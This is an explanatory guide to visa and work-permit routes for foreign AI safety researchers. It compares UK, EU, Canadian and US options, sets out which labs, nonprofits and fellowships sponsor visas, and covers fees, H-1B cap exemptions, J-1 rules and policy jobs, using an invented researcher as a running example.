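Germany grants permanent residence to Blue Card holders after 27 months, or 21 with intermediate German. Most Skilled Workers in the UK will have to wait much longer. Non-EU postdocs often use a separate researcher permit, for which the university signs a hosting agreement.

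The Blue Card doesn't help with every safety job in Europe. Nandini could use one to work for a company in Brussels, but the EU's AI Office would normally require her to be an EU citizen. Several frontier labs have offices in Zurich, but Switzerland doesn't issue Blue Cards. It sets annual quotas for workers from outside Europe, and the employer usually has to show that it couldn't find a suitable Swiss or EU candidate.

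### Canada's two stages

Canada lets skilled workers apply for permanent residence from abroad, or arrive on a temporary permit and apply later. The fees and targets here are as of early 2026.

Canada's Global Talent Stream is usually the quickest way to get a temporary permit to work at a technology company. The employer pays C$1,000 to ask the government to approve the hire, and commits to creating jobs or training for Canadians. The government aims to answer within ten working days and then to process the worker's permit in about two weeks. The worker pays C$240, including the fingerprinting fee, and can't switch employers without a new permit. Universities can hire postdocs without getting the hire approved first.

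Permanent residence in Canada doesn't require an employer. Under Express Entry, candidates receive points for their age, education, languages and work experience, and the government invites the highest scorers to apply. Nandini would score well because she is young, has a doctorate and speaks fluent English. A year of skilled work in Canada would add points. The application costs about C$1,600, and the government aims to decide within six months. A permanent resident can work for any private employer and become a citizen after three years in the country.

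Canada's Express Entry system is only for people who plan to live outside Quebec, but much of the country's AI safety research is in Montreal. Quebec selects its own skilled immigrants and generally wants them to speak good French. An English-speaking researcher can work in Montreal on a temporary permit but may have to learn French or move to Ontario to stay permanently.

### Where the jobs are

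London has the largest group of AI safety employers outside the United States. Google DeepMind, AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research are based there, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in the city. Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train. A researcher on a Global Talent visa who falls out with one employer can apply to several others without moving house.

Canada has strong researchers but fewer employers. Employers in Montreal include the Mila institute and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems. Toronto has the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and the federal government runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

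Jobs in the EU are more scattered. The AI Office and several policy groups are in Brussels, the nonprofit CeSIA is in Paris, and the ELLIS Institute, which does technical safety research, is in Tübingen, Germany. These distances matter less to EU citizens, who can work in any member state. But someone on a Blue Card who loses a job in Tübingen may have only three months to find another, and the nearest suitable vacancy may be in a different country.

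For most technical researchers who could get either, the UK's Global Talent visa is a better choice than Canadian permanent residence, even though it costs more and takes longer to lead to permanent status. Canada makes more sense for someone who already has an offer there or wants a second passport soon.

### Have governments' recruitment drives moved anyone?

In June 2025 the UK set up a Global Talent Taskforce to recruit leading foreign researchers and entrepreneurs, along with a £54 million fund for researchers' relocation and research costs. The fund is for researchers in the eight priority sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy, such as life sciences and digital technologies. It is meant to bring 60 to 80 people to British institutions over five years, counting lead researchers and their teams. The ordinary Global Talent visa brings in far more people. The Migration Advisory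 Committee estimated that those who arrived on it in 2022/23 would benefit the public finances by about £420,000 each and £2.2 billion in all, which implies roughly 5,200 arrivals that year.

The EU and Canada are spending more. The EU promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 through its Choose Europe programme, and in December 2025 Canada announced up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Neither programme is specifically for AI safety.

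In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States and received enough applications to fill the scheme in about a day. The response showed that people will apply when a government makes moving easy, but applying takes little effort, and some applicants may have wanted the permit only as insurance against losing their American jobs.

There is little sign of a wider shift since then. The Boston Consulting Group's tracker shows that moves abroad by highly skilled people rose 4.3% in the year to June 2026, while moves by AI and scientific specialists fell (EconoTimes, *Global Skilled-Talent Mobility Rebounds 4.3% as Gulf Gains Slow*, 2026). Applications from abroad for UK Skilled Worker visas fell 42% in the year to October (*UK Skilled Worker Visa Applications From Abroad Fall 42%*, 2026). Stricter rules for care workers and other lower-paid staff probably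 explain much of the fall in work migration to Britain, so it doesn't show that AI researchers are staying away. But none of these figures shows that the recruitment drives have brought in many safety researchers either.

### The routes compared

The costs are upfront government fees for one person, without dependants or lawyers. The UK figures include the health charge.

| Route | Sponsor | Numerical limit | Cost | Usual decision time | Changing employer |
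|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Skilled Worker, five years | Licensed employer | None | £6,793 for the worker and up to £7,125 for the employer | 3 weeks from abroad | Needs a new sponsor and visa application |
| UK Global Talent, five years | None, but needs an endorsement or a major prize | None | £5,941 | About 6 weeks from abroad on a fast-track route | Free |
| UK High Potential Individual, three years | None | 8,000 a year, due to rise | About £4,000, plus a degree check | 3 weeks from abroad | Free |
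| EU free movement | None | None | Little or nothing | No decision needed | Free |
| EU Blue Card | Employer's job offer | None across the EU, but countries can set one | Varies; under €200 in Germany | Up to 90 days | Possible checks in the first year, then notification at most |
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | Employer | None of its own | C$240 for the worker and C$1,000 for the employer | About 4 weeks | Needs a new permit |
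| Canada, Express Entry | None | Annual immigration targets | About C$1,600 | About 6 months after applying | Free |

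## Which AI companies sponsor visas, and for whom?

The large AI companies generally sponsor visas for permanent safety jobs in the United States. The positions they close to foreigners are mostly jobs involving classified or export-controlled information, and places on some short programmes that lead to permanent jobs.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic's promise to make every reasonable effort to get a visa extends beyond its alignment researchers. The same wording appears in its listings for *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, who makes sure that safety filters work when a new model launches, and *Immigration Coordinator*, an administrative job. The promise is therefore little indication of whether Anthropic has thought about visas for a particular vacancy. Candidates should ask the recruiter which visa the company would use, what would happen if they weren't selected in the H-1B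 lottery, and when the company would start a green card application.

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, makes a similar offer for a safety research job. It sponsors visas but can't guarantee success for every candidate or role.

OpenAI is less explicit about visa sponsorship. Its job listing for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, who would work on the risks of AI that speeds up its own development, offers relocation support but doesn't mention visas. The listing for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* doesn't mention them either. But OpenAI has an immigration team, and the listing for *Head of Global Mobility and Immigration* includes visa sponsorship among that team's responsibilities, so the omission shouldn't be read as a refusal.

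xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to predict. It is now part of SpaceX and uses the name SpaceXSI. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), for an engineer who builds safeguards for image and video generation, mentions neither visas nor citizenship. For a safety job in 2025, xAI asked applicants whether they would need sponsorship now or in the future. A graduate on OPT usually has to answer yes, even though they could start without any help from the company, and an employer can lawfully turn them down for that.

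Google DeepMind and Meta can rely on much larger immigration departments. USCIS approved thousands of H-1B petitions for Google and for Meta in fiscal 2025, though few of those workers work on AI safety. DeepMind is based in London, so many of its foreign researchers need a British visa instead.

### Jobs that require citizenship or a green card

OpenAI accepts only US citizens for a job investigating biological and chemical misuse of its models, because the investigator must be able to hold a security clearance. This comes from *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)*, a copy of the notice on the job board of Khosla Ventures, an investor. The restriction seems to depend more on the subject of the investigations than on the type of work, since OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, which involves looking for models that act too independently, has no citizenship requirement.

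More jobs like the first may appear as labs do more classified testing with the government. OpenAI already employs people to manage its staff's clearances, according to its *Personnel Security Specialist* job listing. Its *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* listing is for someone to run its relations with the agencies that test models for hacking ability. OpenAI favours candidates for that job who already have a top-level clearance, which in practice means Americans.

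xAI restricts some safety jobs for a different reason. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, for someone in Bastrop, Texas, who leads a team enforcing the company's terms of service, cites the export rules for military technology (ITAR). Applicants must be citizens, green card holders, refugees or people with asylum, or be eligible for authorisation from the State Department. xAI's *Senior Analyst, Safety Operations* has the same condition.

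xAI applies arms export rules to this content moderation job, possibly because SpaceX, whose rockets come under those rules, has a factory in Bastrop. Someone on an H-1B can apply in principle, but xAI would have to get a licence for them, and it can fill the job much more easily with someone who doesn't need one.

A government order can also affect foreigners without changing their visas. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic released a newer Fable model in November. If a future order covered a lab's own employees, a foreign safety researcher could keep their job but lose access to the model they were supposed to test.

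### Why fellowships can be harder to enter than permanent jobs

Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its four-month fellowship in AI safety research. Fellows need their own permission to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, even if they work remotely. The fellowship is one of the best ways into the company for someone without much experience, and Anthropic says 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier groups received full-time offers.

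As a result, Anthropic could sponsor an engineer in Pune for a permanent job, but the same engineer couldn't join the fellowship that might have led to that job. Nandini, the invented Indian computer scientist from the earlier sections, could probably join the fellowship on OPT. A classmate who had gone home might be able to join on a British High Potential Individual visa, which doesn't require a sponsor.

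OpenAI offered visa sponsorship as needed for its six-month paid residency for researchers and engineers who are new to AI, according to the University of Miami (2025). xAI has ruled out sponsorship for "AI tutors", who label examples to train its models on safety.

| Company | Job or programme | Terms for foreigners | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Program manager, safeguards | Sponsors visas, without a guarantee | $290,000–365,000 |
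| Anthropic | AI safety fellow | Must already have permission to work | Not a salaried job |
| OpenAI | Researcher, self-improvement safety | Relocation support, no mention of visas | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI | Investigator, biological and chemical misuse | US citizens only | Not known |
| OpenAI | Investigator, AI self-improvement | No mention of visas or citizenship | $288,000–320,000 |
| xAI | Manager, safety operations | Citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, or a State Department licence | Not stated |
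| xAI | Engineer, image and video safety | No mention of visas or citizenship | $180,000–440,000 |
| Thinking Machines | Safety researcher | Sponsors visas, without a guarantee | $350,000–475,000 |

### Do the labs' filings match their words?

Before petitioning for an H-1B, an employer must file a labor condition application (LCA) with the Labor Department. The employer states the job, place and salary, and promises to pay at least the usual wage for that work. The department publishes the applications, and several websites count them by employer.

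Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC — Visa Sponsorship* and Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC — Visa Sponsorship*, from a company that sells immigration services, give these totals:

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | Not listed |
| 2022 | 2 | Not listed |
| 2023 | 10 | 28 |
| 2024 | 55 | 96 |
| 2025 | 156 | 165 |
| 2026 | Not listed | 165 in part of the year |

FrogHire's *Anthropic*, a page on a job-search site, counts 252 applications in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, up 117% from the year before. That implies about 116 in fiscal 2025, 40 fewer than Ellis counts. The two sites may be using different years, since an application from November 2025 belongs to calendar 2025 but fiscal 2026. FrogHire's *OpenAI* counts 239 for fiscal 2026, up from about 117. FrogHire updated the two pages at different times, so its figures don't show which lab filed more.

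The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that both labs' filings grew. They roughly doubled, while employers as a whole filed less. The Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* (2026) records 426,659 applications in the nine months to June 2026, down 8.8%.

The increase at the labs doesn't necessarily mean they became more willing to sponsor. Both were growing very quickly, and a company that doubles its staff will probably double its visa applications too.

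### What an LCA leaves out

It would be a mistake to read Anthropic's 252 applications as 252 foreign safety researchers, for several reasons.

**One application can cover several positions.** The applications that the Labor Department processed in those nine months covered 844,209 positions, or nearly two each. Ellis lists 633 positions at Anthropic's worksites for its 225 applications up to 2025.

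**One worker can need several applications.** MyVisaJobs' *2026 Hiring Signals by Occupation* notes that the application counts include renewals and transfers from other employers. An engineer who joins from Google and later moves from San Francisco to New York could be counted twice without entering the H-1B lottery.

The Labor Department denied only 2,557 of the 437,496 applications it processed, about 0.6%. The difficult steps, the lottery and the petition to USCIS, come later. According to MyVisaJobs, the department certifies more than three positions for every H-1B that USCIS issues.

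**Most of the sponsored workers don't work on safety.** About 81% of Anthropic's applications are for computing and mathematical jobs, and 11% are for business and finance, according to FrogHire. The most common title by far is "member of technical staff", which Anthropic gives both to people who make models more capable and to people who make them safer.

**Labor condition application (LCA) records omit many foreign researchers.** Employers file an LCA only for the H-1B and two similar visas, the H-1B1 and the E-3. They don't need one for someone on OPT, an O-1A, an L-1 or a green card. The records therefore probably miss some of the strongest researchers, who can qualify for an O-1A and avoid the H-1B lottery.

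The applications are more useful for checking whether a particular company sponsors visas than for counting its foreign employees. In *Research, Vision Expertise jobs in United States*, the job-search site Jobright lists nine H-1B sponsorships for Thinking Machines in 2025. That is a small number, but it shows that the company was already sponsoring people in its first year. A candidate considering a lab with no applications should ask whether they would be the first person it sponsors.

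### Do the labs help with green cards?

Ellis has found no PERM applications from Anthropic and concludes that the company doesn't sponsor green cards. PERM is the stage at which an employer tries to show that no qualified American wants the job. By Ellis's count, OpenAI had filed only two applications in 2025.

This is weak evidence that either lab refuses to help. Anthropic's immigration coordinator supports employees through "their visa and green card journeys", and OpenAI's *Global Mobility Manager, Strategic Initiatives* is in charge of green card strategy, including PERM. Several green card categories, such as those for outstanding researchers and people with extraordinary ability, don't need a PERM application. Lab researchers are more likely than most engineers to qualify for these, and researchers who file for themselves leave no record under the employer's name.

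The figures are more worrying for staff without a research record. An operations manager at Anthropic might have no route to a green card except PERM, which Anthropic doesn't appear to have used. Candidates have good reason to ask about this before accepting an offer, because even a wealthy company can pause its PERM applications, as Google did in 2023 after laying off about 12,000 people.

Nobody outside the labs can say how many of their researchers have been delayed by the May 2026 memo on applying for green cards from inside the US, because USCIS doesn't publish applications by employer. The memo would probably affect O-1A holders mainly through their families. The researcher can usually keep working if USCIS refuses the green card application, but their spouse would lose the work permit that normally comes with applying inside the US.

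A lab with a London office might let researchers work there while they wait for a consulate's decision, if they can get a British visa. A ten-person startup in Berkeley would struggle to do the same.

### Who can afford a $103,265 fee?

The H-1B fee that DHS proposed in August 2026 is about 37% of the median salary in Anthropic's applications ($280,000, according to Ellis) and about 27% of the lowest salary OpenAI offers its self-improvement safety researchers. A lab would notice that expense but would rarely reject a good candidate because of it.

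If Anthropic had to pay the fee for each of the 252 applications from fiscal 2026, the total would be about $26 million, a small amount for a company that went public in November at a value of more than $1 trillion. The real bill would be much smaller because the fee wouldn't apply to most renewals and transfers.

The labs already spend a lot on immigration. OpenAI offers $220,000 to $260,000 a year for its mobility manager, at least twice the proposed fee.

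For a safety startup with ten employees and an annual budget of $2 million, the proposed $103,000 H-1B fee would use up about 5% of the budget on a single hire, who might resign six months later. The startup would often do better to hire a slightly weaker American and spend the money on a year of computing power. DHS itself estimated that the fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small businesses, or 76% of those it analysed (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*).

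Some evidence also suggests that losing a foreign hire hurts small companies more. In an interview with Osmonbekov, Wharton School economist Britta Glennon cited research showing that startups that lost out in the H-1B lottery were less likely to obtain patents, go public or be acquired. The lottery was random at the time, so the difference probably isn't due to better companies winning more visas. The research wasn't about AI safety, though, and a nonprofit that publishes evaluations has other measures of success.

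Large companies don't welcome the fee either. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked USCIS in September to withdraw the fee (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Anthropic told DHS in 2023 that the limits of the H-1B system made it hard to hire AI experts. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that changes in immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic has already lost many people.

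### Hiring someone in London first

A lab with foreign offices can avoid the H-1B lottery and fee by employing someone abroad for a year and then transferring them to the US on an L-1 visa. OpenAI advertises its self-improvement safety job in San Francisco and London, so it could offer the same work in either city.

Suppose that it offers the job in December 2026 to Nandini's classmate in Pune:

- **February 2027:** The classmate starts in London on a Skilled Worker visa.
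- **March 2027:** OpenAI enters them in the H-1B draw anyway.
- **October 2027:** If USCIS selected them, they can move to San Francisco.
- **February 2028:** If it didn't, they have worked in London for a year and OpenAI can apply for an L-1.
- **Spring 2028:** With the fast service and no long wait at the consulate, they can move.

Losing the draw would delay the move by about six months, and the classmate would be doing the job throughout. OpenAI would pay up to £7,125 in British fees and about $2,500 for the L-1, compared with over $200,000 for an H-1B if both six-figure fees took effect.

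The main uncertainty is whether USCIS would accept that the classmate's knowledge of OpenAI is specialised enough for an L-1.

Small employers can rarely employ someone abroad for a year and then transfer them to the US on an L-1 visa. Many of them hire people abroad through an outside payroll company, and time spent on that company's payroll doesn't normally count, because the worker has to be employed by the same corporate group.

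Glennon told Osmonbekov that multinationals respond to H-1B restrictions by opening or expanding foreign offices. This means some people don't need to move to California. A researcher who likes London and is on course for settlement there has little reason to give that up for a visa tied to one company.

### Does sponsorship tie researchers to a lab?

It does, but the strength of the tie depends on the visa and on where the person wants to go next.

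| Status | Moving to another lab | Moving to a cap-exempt nonprofit | Starting an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight away, if the work fits the degree | The same | Possible in the first 12 months, but difficult during the extension |
| H-1B, already counted against the limit | Once the new lab files a petition | Once the nonprofit files a petition | The organisation can sponsor its founder, but the first approvals last only 18 months |
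| O-1A | After USCIS approves a new petition | The same | The founder's own company can petition |
| L-1 | Needs a different visa, often through the H-1B draw | Can switch to an H-1B at any time of year, with USCIS approval | Needs a different visa |
| Green card | Free | Free | Free |

An H-1B holder at OpenAI who wants to join Anthropic is in a fairly strong position, because Anthropic has the money and lawyers to file quickly. Moving to a small safety group that has never sponsored anyone would be much harder, as would spending a year on independent research, even with ample savings.

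L-1 holders are the most dependent on their employer. Before agreeing to transfer, they can reduce this risk by asking the lab to keep entering them in the H-1B lottery every March.

A visa's tie to an employer matters most when a researcher disagrees with the lab about safety. A researcher on an H-1B who loses their job after objecting to a launch may have 60 days before their whole family has to leave the US, while a citizen can take months to find another job, so the visa holder has more reason to keep quiet. Safety researchers with frontier lab experience are in demand, which helps, but a public dispute could put off the next employer.

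Unvested shares can also keep people at a lab, but they affect citizens and foreigners alike. It helps foreign employees to consider shares and visa constraints separately when deciding whether they can leave, because a new employer can compensate them for lost shares but can't extend a visa deadline that has already passed.

Anyone who might want to leave should prepare while relations are still good by getting copies of their approval notices, checking whether USCIS has ever counted them against the H-1B limit, and reading what their contract says about repaying relocation costs. Paying for their own immigration lawyer also makes sense, because the lab's lawyer may have to consider the lab's interests too. Researchers with a strong record can also file their own green card petition before they resign.

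## What is open to foreigners at nonprofits, think tanks and universities?

Many American universities and research nonprofits are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can hire foreigners without the March lottery. But a cap-exempt H-1B doesn't let a researcher move straight to a frontier lab, and years at a think tank don't make a non-citizen eligible for most federal jobs.

### Which employers are cap-exempt?

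The law exempts anyone "employed (or has received an offer of employment) at" certain institutions, a phrase that USCIS interpreted in a 2006 memo. The current definitions are in DHS's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024), which took effect on 17 January 2025. An employer can check them in this order:

1. **Is it a university?** Accredited public and nonprofit universities are exempt. For-profit ones aren't.
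2. **Is it a nonprofit affiliated with a university?** The two organisations need a formal link of a kind that the rules recognise.
3. **Is it a nonprofit research organisation?** Research has to be "a fundamental activity" of the organisation, but not its only one.
4. **Will the worker spend at least half their time working for one of these?** If so, the job can be exempt even when the employer isn't.

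Government research bodies are exempt too, but few of them hire foreigners.

A nonprofit can be affiliated with a university in four ways, according to the law firm Mintz (2016). The same board can control both organisations, the university can operate the nonprofit, the nonprofit can be a branch or subsidiary of the university, or the two can have a written affiliation agreement. An independent safety group would normally need the agreement. It has to create an active working relationship for research or education, so writing an occasional paper with a professor wouldn't be enough. Contributing directly to the university's mission also has to be one of the nonprofit's fundamental activities.

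Most safety nonprofits would do better to qualify as research organisations in their own right. This became easier in 2025. Before then, an organisation had to be "primarily engaged" in research, which made it harder for groups that also ran courses or advised governments to qualify. The definition covers applied research and the social sciences, so both a think tank that studies AI liability and a group that tests models for deception can qualify.

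The fourth question can help people at companies. Suppose a startup employs an engineer who spends three days a week on an evaluation project for UC Berkeley. The startup could petition outside the annual limit, even if the engineer did the work from home, because USCIS considers the duties rather than where they are performed. If the project shrank to two days a week, the job would no longer qualify.

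### Why a safety nonprofit might not qualify

To qualify by the second or third route, an organisation needs a decision from the Internal Revenue Service that it is tax-exempt. New safety groups often start as projects of an existing charity, which handles their accounts and employs their staff, so the charity's own status matters. A charity that mostly does administration for other people's projects might struggle to show that research is one of its fundamental activities.

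A new group may also have too little evidence of its research. MeritDraft's *dismissed H-1B Case* summarises an appeal that an organisation lost because its research proposals didn't prove that any projects were under way. The stricter pre-2025 test applied then, but a group with published papers and current projects is still in a much stronger position than one with only a grant and a plan.

Some safety organisations do little research. A group that mainly lobbies, makes grants or runs introductory courses might have to use the ordinary visa lottery, although directing other people's research on an ongoing basis can count as research.

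Even at an exempt employer, the job has to meet the H-1B standard. A policy analyst's job can be open to people with degrees in economics, political science or computer science, provided each subject is directly related to the duties. If a degree in any subject would do, the job doesn't qualify. Small nonprofits that deliberately write broad job adverts can have trouble meeting this standard.

DHS may also narrow the exemption. In August 2026 it sent the White House a proposed rule that would change who qualifies, but did not release the text, according to Espinoza Jaen (2026). DHS would still have to publish the proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule. Congress wrote the exemptions for universities and research nonprofits into law, so DHS can't abolish them, but it could bring back a stricter definition of a research nonprofit. A candidate whose employer relies on the 2025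 wording has good reason to file soon.

### What happens when a cap-exempt worker moves to a lab?

Suppose Nandini, the invented Indian computer scientist from the earlier sections, joins METR in January 2027 and switches from OPT to a cap-exempt H-1B in 2028. In September 2029 Anthropic offers her a job. Because USCIS has never counted her against the cap, Anthropic has to enter her in the March 2030 lottery, and she can't start until October, 13 months after the offer.

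If she isn't selected, she can stay at METR and try again the following March. That is a big advantage over someone at a lab whose OPT is about to expire. Her time at METR counts towards the usual six-year limit on an H-1B, though, so she can't keep trying forever unless her green card application is far enough along to extend her stay.

She could avoid the wait by getting an O-1A, which her work at METR might help her do. Or she could keep her exempt job at METR and work part-time for Anthropic on a second H-1B, which doesn't require the lottery as long as she holds the METR job. Few labs are likely to want a part-time alignment researcher, but the arrangement could suit an adviser.

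Moving between exempt employers is much easier. Nandini could go from METR to UC Berkeley, or to another qualifying research nonprofit, as soon as the new employer filed its petition.

### What do particular organisations offer?

METR offers cap-exempt H-1Bs mainly to technical staff. According to a 2023 notice, other candidates have only a small chance of sponsorship, and only if they are exceptional. It makes sense for an operations specialist to ask about sponsorship before spending a week on METR's work tests.

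FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sponsors visas for staff who work in person. Its *Research Scientist* notice also offers Singapore as a location. The organisation can hire remotely in most countries, as a contractor or through an outside company that acts as the local employer, so a researcher who can't get an American visa can still work for it.

Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from misaligned models, has a "visa sponsorship" label in 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*, a job-board page from November 2026. The label applies to the whole organisation, so it doesn't guarantee sponsorship for a particular job. The page also lists salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for researchers, as much as many lab jobs pay, so a foreigner doesn't always have to take a pay cut to avoid the lottery.

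Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals. It sponsors visas in the UK and the US, according to its job listing *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, and helps each recruit look for a suitable route but doesn't guarantee one. The job is in person, in London or San Francisco. According to its *Careers at Apollo* page, Apollo is also building a security product, so candidates for San Francisco should ask whether their legal employer would be a tax-exempt nonprofit. If not, they would probably have to enter the H-1B visa lottery.

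The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has tried to sponsor a few people, including some outside research. Ellis' *Center for AI Safety* lists two labor condition applications (the filing that precedes an H-1B petition) in 2025 and three in 2023. The five positions were two research engineers, two project managers and the director of a programme to bring people into the field. As with the labs, these filings don't show whether USCIS approved the visas.

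The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British nonprofit, so its foreign staff in London need a British visa, not an H-1B. It has offered sponsorship for research posts in the past. RAND's main activity is research, which should make it exempt from the H-1B cap, and it has sponsored H-1B workers. But because it works for the US military, its policies vary a lot between vacancies.

| Organisation | Location | Visa sponsorship | H-1B draw |
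|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Berkeley | Likely for technical jobs, rare for others | No |
| FAR.AI | Berkeley, Singapore or remote | For staff who work in person | Probably not |
| Redwood Research | San Francisco Bay Area | Yes, according to a job board | Probably not |
| Apollo Research | London or San Francisco | UK and US, without a guarantee | Depends on the legal employer |
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | Has filed for at least five positions | Probably not |
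| GovAI | Mainly London | Has offered it for some posts | Not relevant in the UK |
| RAND | Several US cities and Cambridge, UK | Depends on the job | Probably not |

"Probably not" means the organisation seems to fit the definition of a research nonprofit. USCIS decides this when it receives a petition, so candidates should ask whether the employer has ever had a cap-exempt petition approved.

### Starting with a doctorate

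American doctoral programmes in computer science generally admit students of any nationality, and usually pay their tuition and a stipend in return for research or teaching. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that more than 40% of people with science and engineering doctorates in the US are foreign-born. Three-quarters of the international students who earned such a doctorate there between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023.

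However, foreign students have fewer sources of money. For example, the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships are only for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Winners can work with a supervisor who has no grant money to spare, while foreign students more often have to find one who can pay them.

Most foreign doctoral students hold an F-1 visa. They can normally work up to 20 hours a week on campus during term, and can take an internship elsewhere through Curricular Practical Training (CPT) if it is part of their degree. Many use CPT to spend a summer at a lab or safety nonprofit. Students who use 12 months of full-time CPT lose their right to OPT at that level of study.

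People of some nationalities can't easily get that far. Besides the travel bans, a 2020 proclamation by Trump bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, even if their own work has nothing to do with weapons.

At British universities, many foreigners who want to do doctoral research in AI need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office uses to screen people in sensitive subjects. Americans, Canadians and EU citizens are exempt, but Indians and Chinese aren't.

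### Is there a limit on how long students can stay?

In July 2026 DHS finalised a rule that would have let students and exchange visitors into the US for no more than four years at a time, but it never took effect. A federal judge in Boston blocked it on 14 September, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down completely on 16 November, according to NAFSA (2026), an international education association that was one of the plaintiffs. The government can still appeal.

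*Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the judge, Dennis Saylor, found that DHS had acted arbitrarily and exceeded its legal powers. Students can therefore stay for as long as their course lasts if they follow the conditions of their visa.

Besides forcing many doctoral students to apply for an extension, the rule would have restricted students from changing universities during their first year, according to the American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026). A student whose supervisor left for another university might have been unable to follow.

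### What if OPT becomes too expensive?

The proposed OPT fees still threaten the university route. O'Brien explains that DHS would charge the university, not the student, for each recommendation the university made. A science graduate who used all three years would cost their university $100,000. A university would have little reason to spend that on someone about to leave for a company. Public comments on the proposal closed on 9 November 2026.

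Cap-exempt employers would then have a large advantage, because they can hire a student who has no OPT. A student has 60 days after finishing a course to leave the country or apply to change status. METR could petition for Nandini before she graduated and pay for the fast service, while a lab would have to wait for the next lottery.

DHS automatically extends a graduate's expiring OPT only if their employer has petitioned under the annual limit, and then until 1 April at the latest. Someone who moves from OPT to a university or nonprofit therefore has to stop working if USCIS hasn't approved the petition by the time the OPT runs out.

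### The J-1 and the two years at home

Universities often bring in foreign postdocs and visiting researchers on a J-1 exchange visa instead of an H-1B. The J-1 is quicker to arrange and has no annual limit, and a research scholar can usually stay for up to five years.

The risk is a rule that makes some J-1 holders spend a total of two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, an L-1 or a green card. Outside medicine, it applies in two situations:

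- The US government or the person's own government helped to fund the exchange.
- The person's field is on a US list of skills that their country needs.

The State Department removed India, China and Brazil, among others, from the skills list in December 2024, so the two-year rule probably wouldn't apply to Nandini if she took a J-1 postdoc funded by an ordinary university grant. A Kenyan who came on a Fulbright scholarship would have to spend two years in Kenya before taking an H-1B job at METR, because the US government funds Fulbrights.

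Researchers can ask for a waiver, usually with a letter from their own government saying it doesn't object. Such a letter rarely works for people funded by the American government. They may still be able to get an O-1A, but have to apply for it at a consulate abroad.

The visa stamp or the exchange paperwork usually shows whether an official thinks the rule applies, though officials sometimes get it wrong. Anyone choosing between a J-1 and an H-1B should check whether the rule applies before accepting, because leaving the J-1 programme early doesn't remove the obligation.

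### Policy work outside government

Think tanks are the main way for non-citizens to work on American AI policy. Non-citizens who work there can publish research, brief congressional staff and testify at hearings. Some of these jobs are at universities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, is part of Georgetown University, so it can use the university's exemption from the annual H-1B limit.

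American policy careers usually involve moving between think tanks, Congress and federal agencies. An American might spend two years at a think tank, three on a Senate committee and then join CAISI. A colleague on an H-1B could take only the think tank job, and one with a green card could usually take only the think tank and Senate jobs.

Non-citizens who haven't worked in government are at a disadvantage in the work itself as well as in getting hired. Former officials know which memos ministers or agency heads read, and they have contacts who will respond to them. A non-citizen can make up some of the difference by becoming the recognised expert on a technical subject, such as how to verify what a data centre is doing, but this is harder for a generalist.

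US election law also restricts some advocacy jobs, because it bars foreign nationals, except green card holders, from taking part in decisions about election spending. A Canadian on a work visa could analyse AI bills for a campaign group, but couldn't help decide which candidates it should support.

For some foreigners, a few years of work in Washington may be most useful as preparation for a government job in another country. An Indian analyst at Georgetown, for example, could apply for a policy job at AISI, and a French colleague could apply to the EU's AI Office.

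### Can foreigners join the short programmes?

Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship or training programme that lasts a few months. Redwood Research, for instance, has no fellowship of its own and sends applicants to MATS or the Astra Fellowship, according to its careers page. Short programmes are often less able than permanent employers to sponsor visas, because the paperwork can take as long as the programme.

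| Programme | Length and location | Permission to work | Remote places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months, Berkeley or London | Must already have it for the US, UK or Canada | Yes, within those countries |
| MATS | About three months, mainly Berkeley and London | Takes people from many countries, who should ask which visa they need | Limited |
| GovAI fellowships | About three months, mainly London | Has sponsored British visas in past rounds | Limited |
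| Horizon Fellowship | Up to two years, mainly Washington | Depends on where the fellow works | Few |

The terms for MATS, GovAI and Horizon can change between rounds, so applicants should check the current ones.

Anthropic sponsors visas for its staff but not for its fellows. Unlike staff, fellows with the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada can work there entirely from home, but they must be in one of those countries throughout the fellowship. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a weekly stipend of $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300, plus about $15,000 a month for computing.

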